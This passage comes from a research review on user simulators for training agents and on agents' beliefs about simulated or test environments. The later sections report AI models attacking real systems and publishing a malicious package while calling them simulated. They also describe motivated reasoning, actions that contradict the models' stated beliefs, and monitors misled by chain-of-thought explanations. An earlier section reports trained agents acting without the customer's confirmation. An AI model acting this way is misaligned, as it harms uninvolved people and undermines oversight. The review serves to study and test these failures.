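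Personas and real opening messages helped, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the one trained with the persona simulator in 58.5 per cent of WildBench comparisons. Running the persona simulator on newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters brought no significant gain, with assistants scoring 57.5 and 59.2 per cent on the checklists. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 per cent, and only the step to 32 billion made a clear difference. The assistant trained with the smallest fine-tuned simulator did at least as well as the one trained with the largest persona simulator.

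Suh and colleagues attribute the results to the variety of situations in training. In a conversation, the user is the assistant's environment, and a model role-playing the user gives much the same orderly follow-up each time. An assistant trained only on such follow-ups gets no practice with confusing ones. Consistent with this, the gap between the assistants widened in later turns when they talked to the fine-tuned simulator, but stayed flat with a role-playing one. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the fine-tuned simulator was also vaguer, less cooperative and different in style.

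Compared with basic role-play, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in maths or coding. Customer service resembles both groups of tasks, since the agent must find out what the customer wants and then make exactly the right change to a database.

A fine-tuned simulator can also become less realistic as the assistant changes, because it learned only how people respond to the ChatGPT models of 2023 and 2024. Suh and colleagues propose starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns from each. Errors then have fewer turns to build up, but the assistant may not learn to ask questions that help only much later.

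### Training with incomplete replies

One remedy for simulated customers who say too much is to hide some of what they say from the agent. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a cooperative simulated user in *Not Every User Says It All*. They split each reply into sentences and, with a fixed probability, replaced each sentence with a marker indicating that it was inaudible. They always left the opening message intact. The simulated user still saw its own full messages, so it didn't know what the agent had missed.

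Masking isolates one change because it leaves the simulated customer's knowledge and goals the same. A prompt telling the simulator to be vague might also alter the customer's goals or mood, and a smaller model would differ in many ways at once.

Bao and colleagues trained agents with GRPO on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. They then tested every agent at every level of masking. The table gives success rates for the agent with 4 billion parameters.

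| Sentences masked in training | τ²-Bench, none masked | 20% masked | 40% masked | ToolWOZ, none masked | 20% masked | 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| None | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |

On τ²-Bench, the agent trained with fully informative users fell from 53.9 to 41.2 per cent when 40 per cent of the sentences in users' replies were missing. Training on replies with the same share missing showed no benefit, as that agent scored 39.2 per cent in the same test. The 2-point difference is well within the noise, since the higher score had a standard deviation of 8.8 points between test rounds. The agent trained on incomplete replies also did worse when tested with complete ones, scoring 47.1 per cent.

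Mixing masked and unmasked replies, or increasing the masking gradually, didn't help reliably either. These schedules scored 43.1 and 42.2 per cent on τ²-Bench with 40 per cent masked, and 77.8 and 75.4 on ToolWOZ. The best of these results is about 3 points above the agent trained with full replies, which is less than the difference of up to 6.1 points between three runs of one configuration.

The tests were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The τ²-Bench comparison used 34 tasks, and the smaller, 2-billion-parameter agent did better on them after training with 40 per cent masked (38.9 against 33.3 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant. The general conclusion that masked training doesn't help is based on the lack of a consistent gain across two benchmarks and two sizes of agent.

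Training with fully informative users made a 4-billion-parameter agent more likely to act without the customer's confirmation, a side effect that the success rate doesn't show. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed action was masked, the untrained agent asked again in 74 per cent of cases and went ahead in 18 per cent. After training, it went ahead in 78 per cent. The reward depended only on the final database, and a cooperative customer nearly always agrees, so waiting for an answer rarely improved the reward. With a real customer, the agent might exchange a chair that the customer had just decided to keep.

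### Why more questions did not help

On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues told the agent that replies might be incomplete and that it should ask the customer to repeat themselves before acting. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked turn. With 40 per cent masked, success rose 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell 1.2 points for the trained one, both within the noise.

To find out why, Bao and colleagues took 150 conversations at a point where a needed detail seemed to have been lost and continued each one from there in several ways. Restoring the original reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking once for a repeat recovered 41 per cent of that gain, but asking whenever something was masked recovered only 12 per cent. Telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered 14 per cent.

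A later check found that 39 of the 150 conversations had lost no required booking detail and six more had partly wrong labels. In the remaining 105, one request recovered 25 per cent of the loss, so a well-timed question helps less than it first appeared to.

The 4-billion-parameter agents were also poor at recognising which details they lacked, and an agent that can't do this wastes many of its questions. When Bao and colleagues asked them which details the customer hadn't given, the agents named 62 to 65 per cent of the missing details but also 53 to 58 per cent of those they already had. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, named 75 per cent of the missing details and only 2 per cent of those it already had.

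On τ²-Bench, when a customer's order number, address or similar detail was masked, the trained agent asked for it in 76 per cent of cases and obtained it in 94 per cent of those. Bao and colleagues estimate that missing details of this kind explain only about one point of the 12.7-point drop, so asking too few questions was not the main problem. The rest of the drop must come from other missing content or from how the agent handles the conversation afterwards.

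### Giving credit to individual turns

Under GRPO, every turn in an attempt receives the same advantage, so an agent that asks a useful question and then repeats a failed search gets equal credit for both actions. Bao and colleagues developed state-grouped policy optimisation (STAGPO) to credit such actions separately.

Before each action, the agent writes a note that the user can't see. The note records what the task needs, what is missing and what the agent has tried. A program reduces the note to a short key, such as "restaurant booking; area, food and party size known; last search returned results". Turns with the same key count as the same situation, even if one user wants Italian food and another wants Chinese. Bao and colleagues compare turns with the same key if they come from at least three of the eight attempts at a task.

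For turn t of an attempt that lasts T turns and earns reward R, the return is

G = 0.95^(T − t) · R,

so a success soon after the turn counts for more than a distant one. The turn's advantage is

A = A_attempt + (G − Ḡ) / σ,

where A_attempt is the ordinary GRPO advantage, Ḡ is the average return of turns with the same key, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the task. The method caps the second term at 3 in either direction.

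Suppose that four of eight attempts succeed, so σ is 0.5 and A_attempt is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Three attempts reach a turn where the booking day is unknown. Two ask for the day and succeed three and five turns later, giving returns of 0.86 and 0.77. The third guesses the day and fails, giving a return of 0. The average return is 0.54, and the three turns receive advantages of about +1.63, +1.46 and −2.09. The guess is therefore penalised more heavily than the other turns of the failed attempt.

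The table shows success on ToolWOZ when the test masks 40 per cent of sentences.

| Users in training | 2B agent, GRPO | 2B agent, STAGPO | 4B agent, GRPO | 4B agent, STAGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replies | 63.7% | 72.9% | 74.6% | 80.8% |
| 40% masked | 72.0% | 76.8% | 74.8% | 81.5% |

Most of the improvement from STAGPO comes from assigning credit more precisely, and it appears even when the simulated users give complete replies during training. Masked training, in which the replies are incomplete, added 3.9 points for the smaller agent but only 0.7 for the larger one. Bao and colleagues conclude that STAGPO makes such training useful, which these results support to some extent for the smaller agent.

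The small agent's 63.7 per cent comes from the earlier experiment, where GRPO with 40 per cent masked scored 62.1. Changing the training settings and using a validation test to choose the best checkpoint raised the GRPO score to the 72.0 in the table, a larger change than the 4.8-point difference between GRPO and STAGPO. The larger agent's results come from single runs.

But another comparison supports the explanation. Before STAGPO training, the small agent imitated 33 of its own successful conversations. Ordinary GRPO from the same starting point reached 62.5 per cent, or 60.1 per cent if the agent also wrote the notes. The notes therefore helped only when training used them to compare turns. Rewarding the agent for accurate notes had failed in earlier trials because accuracy was unrelated to success among attempts at the same task.

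On τ²-Bench, the larger agent scored 42.7 per cent with STAGPO and 41.7 per cent when trained on a mixture of masking levels, a difference too small to show which method is better. Zeng and colleagues also adjust credit by turn in *LOGIGEN*, but they subtract from the advantage of any turn that moves the database further from the correct state or breaks a rule. This method needs no notes from the agent, but it needs a known final state for every task.

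### Reward from the simulated user

The methods so far take the reward from a database or a separate judge, but *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) takes it from the simulated user. Before writing each message, the simulator produces a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply. The assessment includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and judgements of whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether the user would criticise or praise the reply.

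The idea has some appeal because people often don't say what they think of the assistant. In the WildChat data, 84.6 per cent of the labelled user turns neither criticised nor praised it. But WildChat does not record what the users thought. The assessments of their satisfaction are guesses that Gemini 3.1 Pro made from the conversations, and the simulator learned to reproduce them.

Naous and colleagues compared the ratings with people's ratings from *SimulatorArena*. The rank correlation was 0.38 for the 4-billion-parameter simulator and 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratings partly reflect people's judgment, but the correlations are weak for a signal meant to replace it.

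They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators. The reward came either from the simulator's ratings or from a separate 14-billion-parameter judge.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | WildBench requirements met | Training compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.10 |
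| Fine-tuned | Judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned with hidden assessments | Judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned with hidden assessments | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.45 |

The clear result is that compute fell by more than half with no visible loss in quality. The differences between the trained assistants are small, and the reported spread covers repeated sampling from each assistant, not repeated training. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored the WildBench replies, so the simulator may have passed the grader's preferences on to the assistant. No people compared these assistants.

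For an agent with tools, such a rating would need to be combined with a database check, because customers can't see what the agent recorded. The rating could then penalise an agent that completes the exchange but ignores half of what the customer said.

### Human-like users and less informative users

Suh and colleagues found that a more realistic simulated user improved training, while Bao and colleagues found that a less informative one did not. Both the changes and the tests differed considerably between the two studies.

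| Study | Change to the simulated user | Task | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | More random replies | Customer service with tools | Database, with GPT-4.1 as customer |
| Suh and colleagues | Training on people's messages | Writing and general conversation | 283 people, and models |
| Bao and colleagues | Random sentences removed | Retail and bookings with tools | Task success with a simulated user |
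| Naous and colleagues | Hidden ratings of the assistant | General conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

A simulator trained on people's messages also leaves things out, but with some regularity. People may give the purpose of a letter but forget to say who will read it, and they answer when asked. An assistant can learn from such patterns, which random deletion lacks. The marker also shows the agent that something is missing, while a customer who forgets a detail gives no such sign. These differences may explain why one change helped and the other didn't, but none of these studies tested both on the same tasks.

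The reward may matter as much. A judge that scores a conversation from 0 to 10 can give a slightly better reply a higher score. If a benchmark gives only 1 or 0 and a lost detail makes every attempt at a task fail, all the attempts score 0, even if some were better than others. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of different attempts, so the agent learns nothing from that task. Suh and colleagues also found no significant gain in maths and coding, where answers are right or wrong, so their results conflict less with those of Bao and colleagues than they first seem to.

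Suh and colleagues' assistants are the only trained models in these four studies that people tried. The human evidence is therefore limited to a small writing assistant, which benefited detectably from training with a simulated user modelled on real messages but not from training with a basic, cooperative role-playing user. Only tests with simulated users support the findings that an agent can overfit to a predictable customer, that it stops waiting for confirmation and that STAGPO helps when details are missing.

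Suh and colleagues see the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected on τ-bench as a first step towards simulating realistic customers for tool-using agents. The simulator built by Suh and colleagues would not work for this, for the same reasons that UserLM-8b did badly on τ-bench.

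## Agents that suspect a simulation or wrongly assume one

An agent may notice that a model is writing its tool responses and behave differently, which makes a safety test misleading. It may also mistake real systems for simulated ones and do real damage. Developers saw both problems in 2026.

Simulation awareness is an agent's stated belief, right or wrong, that its surroundings are simulated. Evaluation awareness is the belief that someone is testing it. An agent can have the first without the second, for example when it expects simulated computers in a hacking exercise but doesn't suspect that the exercise tests its conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues point out in the UK AI Security Institute report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) that the two beliefs can distort a test in opposite directions. An agent that thinks nothing is real may do things in a test that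 it would not do in ordinary use, while an agent that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual.

### How Petri simulates an agent's surroundings

Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic for testing whether a model misbehaves. A person writes a short "seed" instruction, such as one to test whether a shop's agent will falsify a delivery record under pressure from a manager. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario, writes the agent's instructions, and simulates the user and any tools the agent calls. A judge model then scores the transcript. The scenario can look contrived because the auditor also has to steer the conversation towards the behaviour in the seed.

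*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures realism in two ways. For the first, verbalised evaluation awareness, judge models score how far the agent voices a suspicion that it is in a test. This gives a lower bound on suspicion, because an agent can suspect a test without writing so. For the second, the realism win rate, a copy of the tested model compares an audit transcript with a transcript of real use, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit as more realistic. This comparison gives something closer to an upper bound on suspicion, because a model that can spot the audit when asked may never have considered the question while working.

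Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion in 17 to 21 per cent of audits. In another study they cite, models rated the audit as the less realistic transcript in 95 per cent of pairs.

### More realistic replies and a familiar harness

Ahlqvist and colleagues' first remedy, critique refinement, spends more computation on everything the auditor writes:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool response.
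2. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it.
3. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one, which then goes through a second round.
4. Four drafts go through this process in parallel, and a knockout of pairwise comparisons picks the one that the agent sees.

Their second remedy, DISH, runs the agent in a real coding harness (the software that normally surrounds a coding agent), such as Claude Code. The system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders then match those in real use, but the auditor still invents the results. The table gives realism win rates, which are comparable only within each test because the two tests used different scenarios.

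| Tested model | Ordinary Petri, 149 scenarios | With critique refinement | Ordinary Petri, 24 coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the two remedies worked better than either alone, but every model except Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still identified the audit over 90% of the time. The gain from critique refinement may also be somewhat overstated, because copies of the same model criticise the drafts, choose between them and judge the final transcript. That is defensible if the aim is to convince that model, but it doesn't show that another observer would find the audits more realistic.

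Revising the scenarios to be more realistic also moved them away from their seeds and the purpose of the audit, most of all when GPT-5.5 was the critic. GPT-5.5 considered the seed's goal in only about 9 per cent of its critiques, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8.

Realistic audits found different misbehaviour from ordinary ones. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios that combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to consult. The realistic versions no longer contained that combination, and GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work, though it had refused them when the harm was obvious. An unrealistic simulator can therefore make one model look more dangerous than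 it is and another look safer.

### Continuing a real session

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) made its tests realistic mainly by continuing real users' sessions. A model chose a natural place to cut each of 100 recorded coding sessions from a public collection, and an auditor then wrote the user's messages and the tool results for up to three more exchanges. The auditor introduced a small temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file when the agent's own had just failed. Testing three agents with three kinds of temptation on each session gave 900 audits.

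A judge compared a sample of these audits with other real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42 per cent of the time. The original sessions, judged in the same way, scored 43 per cent, which provides a baseline for interpreting the audits' score. Audits that Petri generated from scratch scored 29 per cent.

However, the comparison is less demanding than it looks. The judge read the whole transcript, including the long real part before the cut, and 92 per cent of the variation in scores was due to which session the audit continued. A judge that saw only the simulated exchanges might distinguish them from real ones more easily. The simulation also lasted only three exchanges, which left little time for state drift.

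No agent said that it was in a test, and agents voiced suspicion in only five of the 900 transcripts, compared with one in 100 untouched sessions. Invented details can reveal a simulator, as when Kimi K3 remarked that a made-up file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

### Google's Mirror Dimension

In November 2026 Google presented the Mirror Dimension, a closed imitation of the web for training and testing agents that use the Chrome browser. According to Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026), it has shops, social networks and bank dashboards, and Google built it partly because an agent that recognises a simulation may change its behaviour. Models wrote the sites in advance as executable environments.

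Infobae explains that an agent may suspect a test if a site is static and its buttons do nothing. This is one of the cues Google wanted to remove. According to Google's account in El Español's *La IA a través del espejo* (2026), a person chooses the tasks a site should support, and specialised agents design, build and inspect the site. One agent works out the necessary features, such as a shopping cart that keeps its contents, another writes the code, and a third looks for script errors and layout faults.

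The network can also reveal a simulation. When an agent opens a real address such as YouTube's, Google's system redirects the request to a local copy. A browser would normally show a security warning because the copy lacks a valid certificate for YouTube, so the system issues its own certificates, which the test browser accepts. Nothing can leave the closed network, so Google can safely hide malicious instructions in the pages and see whether an agent obeys them.

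Working code removes the inconsistencies of a simulator that generates each page on the fly, but it doesn't supply believable content. An agent that knows the real YouTube could still notice that familiar videos are missing. Comparing how often the same agent suspects a test in the Mirror Dimension and on live sites would show how well the design works.

### Real systems described as simulated

Anthropic's Claude models made the opposite mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that they had reached real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to find a secret piece of text held by a fictional company. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In September, in a fuller assessment covering four incidents, Anthropic added that none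 of the prompts had specified which systems belonged to the exercise.

Two of the four models described the real internet as simulated. The other two misjudged what the exercise included.

| Model | What it stated about the real systems |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of an elaborate simulated internet |
| Internal research model | They were part of a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
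| Claude Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were exercise machines, though it never called them simulated |

Mythos 5 did the most serious damage linked to a claim of simulation. It published a malicious package in a real public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, it described 72 per cent of the tool responses as part of the simulation and clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only 1 per cent. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

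Anthropic then stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 per cent of answers. The share fell to about 15 per cent over roughly the next 200 actions and was close to zero when the model published the package.

The internal research model put much more effort into working out whether its environment was real. It ran tests and found genuine security certificates, but replies seemed too fast for the real internet, and it concluded that it was in a replica. Later it saw a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck.

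Opus 4.7 said that the company was real in 89 per cent of its answers, and that it had permission in 75 per cent. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which it acted against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent. The remedy in this case is to state the limits of the task, which would be useful whether or not the model treats its surroundings as real.

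### The Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, but in this case the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into the software project of a real person unconnected to the test, and referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

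Järviniemi and colleagues investigated whether the model would have stopped if it had known the situation was real. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator writing the tool responses, or asked it about the situation.

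After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was outside the task. But when it resumed work, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. A further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

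The models often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found them most often in Mythos 5's answers.

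### How often models considered services simulated

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented security exercises in Petri. Most of the models considered, in a majority of their runs, whether online services such as GitHub were simulated. But every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

A narrower suspicion is that the tool responses themselves are made up. This was correct here, because a language model was writing them.

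| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Mythos 5 attacked most often but seldom said that its tool results were fabricated, so such a suspicion can't explain most of its attacks. GPT-6 Astra's figure is much harder to interpret, because the model nearly always recognised the simulation and might act differently on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the task's limits. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models also say this in real use.

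The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret because those models suspected a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so unprompted in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may behave better, or they may be better at recognising this kind of test.

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it built a simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model correctly said that something in its surroundings was fake. For instance, the simulated people's messages read as though a language model had written them. A simulation can't easily test whether a model would wrongly call the real world simulated.

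### Instructions, momentum and motivated reasoning

Anthropic first attributed the behaviour to a false belief that followed from the prompt. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a model engaged in motivated reasoning may not simply believe what it writes. In September Anthropic agreed that it had relied too much on the models' own statements.

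The prompt does explain how the belief could begin. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, an agent's belief after seeing evidence e is

P(simulated | e) / P(real | e) = [P(simulated) / P(real)] · [P(e | simulated) / P(e | real)].

Suppose the prompt makes an agent 95 per cent sure that it is in a simulation (odds of 19 to 1). Two independent observations that are each ten times as likely on the real internet should reduce its confidence to 16 per cent. If good replicas make each observation only 1.2 times as likely on the real internet, the agent should still be 93 per cent sure. Giving simulated sites valid certificates, as the Mirror Dimension does, makes a test more realistic but also makes a certificate weaker evidence that a site is real.

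In one of its main comparisons, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool responses one at a time. The copies classed 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system, compared with 1 per cent in the incident. But they saw the responses without the preceding context, so they had not been told that everything was simulated. This weakens the comparison, because some of the gap may reflect reasonable trust in the prompt rather than bias. Giving the copies the original prompt with each response would separate the two.

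Even a reasonable belief that the target was simulated would not justify the actions. At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. At those odds, attacking makes sense only if 0.95B > 0.05H, where B is the value of solving the exercise and H is the harm from attacking a real target. The harm would have to be less than 19 times the value of one test answer. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent at most. Across similar exchanges, it became completely certain that the target was not real in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7 per cent.

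The best evidence for motivated reasoning is that the model's actions hardly depended on its stated belief. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. The Institute's experiment with edited summaries found the same mismatch between answers and actions, without the false prompt about internet access.

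A tendency to continue what was already in the transcript probably contributed as well. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when the model read it last, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed it. The Institute's replays started with an attack already under way, so they can't fully separate this tendency from attempts to finish the task.

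An agent's claim that it is in a simulation can mislead reviewers, whatever the cause of the claim. Anthropic's monitor, a model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought but left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A monitor should therefore assess an agent's actions separately from its explanation of them.

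### Whether simulated training produces the belief

Anthropic suggests that training may have made its models too quick to assume they are in a simulation, since many of their training environments are simulated. This is plausible because the assumption is usually correct in training, and acting on it there harms nobody.

But neither investigation shows that training in simulated environments caused the belief. The Institute lacked information about the training, and Anthropic found no definitive cause. Anthropic did find reinforcement learning episodes in which Mythos 5 called reckless or dishonest behaviour acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. In one, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission. Such cases made up about 0.025 per cent of the model's training episodes and were concentrated in flawed computer-use tasks that could not be solved as intended. Zhang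 and colleagues found similar flaws in their generated websites.

This behaviour became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't encouraging it overall. Simulated training could still have taught the model to expect simulations, because an agent could learn this without often writing about it. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model with different shares of recognisably simulated environments, then comparing how the copies interpret the same mixed evidence about whether a situation is real.

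Better evidence suggests that training can reduce the biased reasoning. Anthropic built training environments in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and only stopping earns a reward. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that continued from the same checkpoint midway through training but used more of these environments. Biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with lower being better, averaged 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 in the version with more of these environments and 4.1 in the released model. The test used 12 simulated scenarios, so the size of the benefit on the real internet remains unknown.

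Anthropic left an early set of these environments out of the released model's training because it suspected they made the model lazy and its staff preferred using the version trained without them. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.
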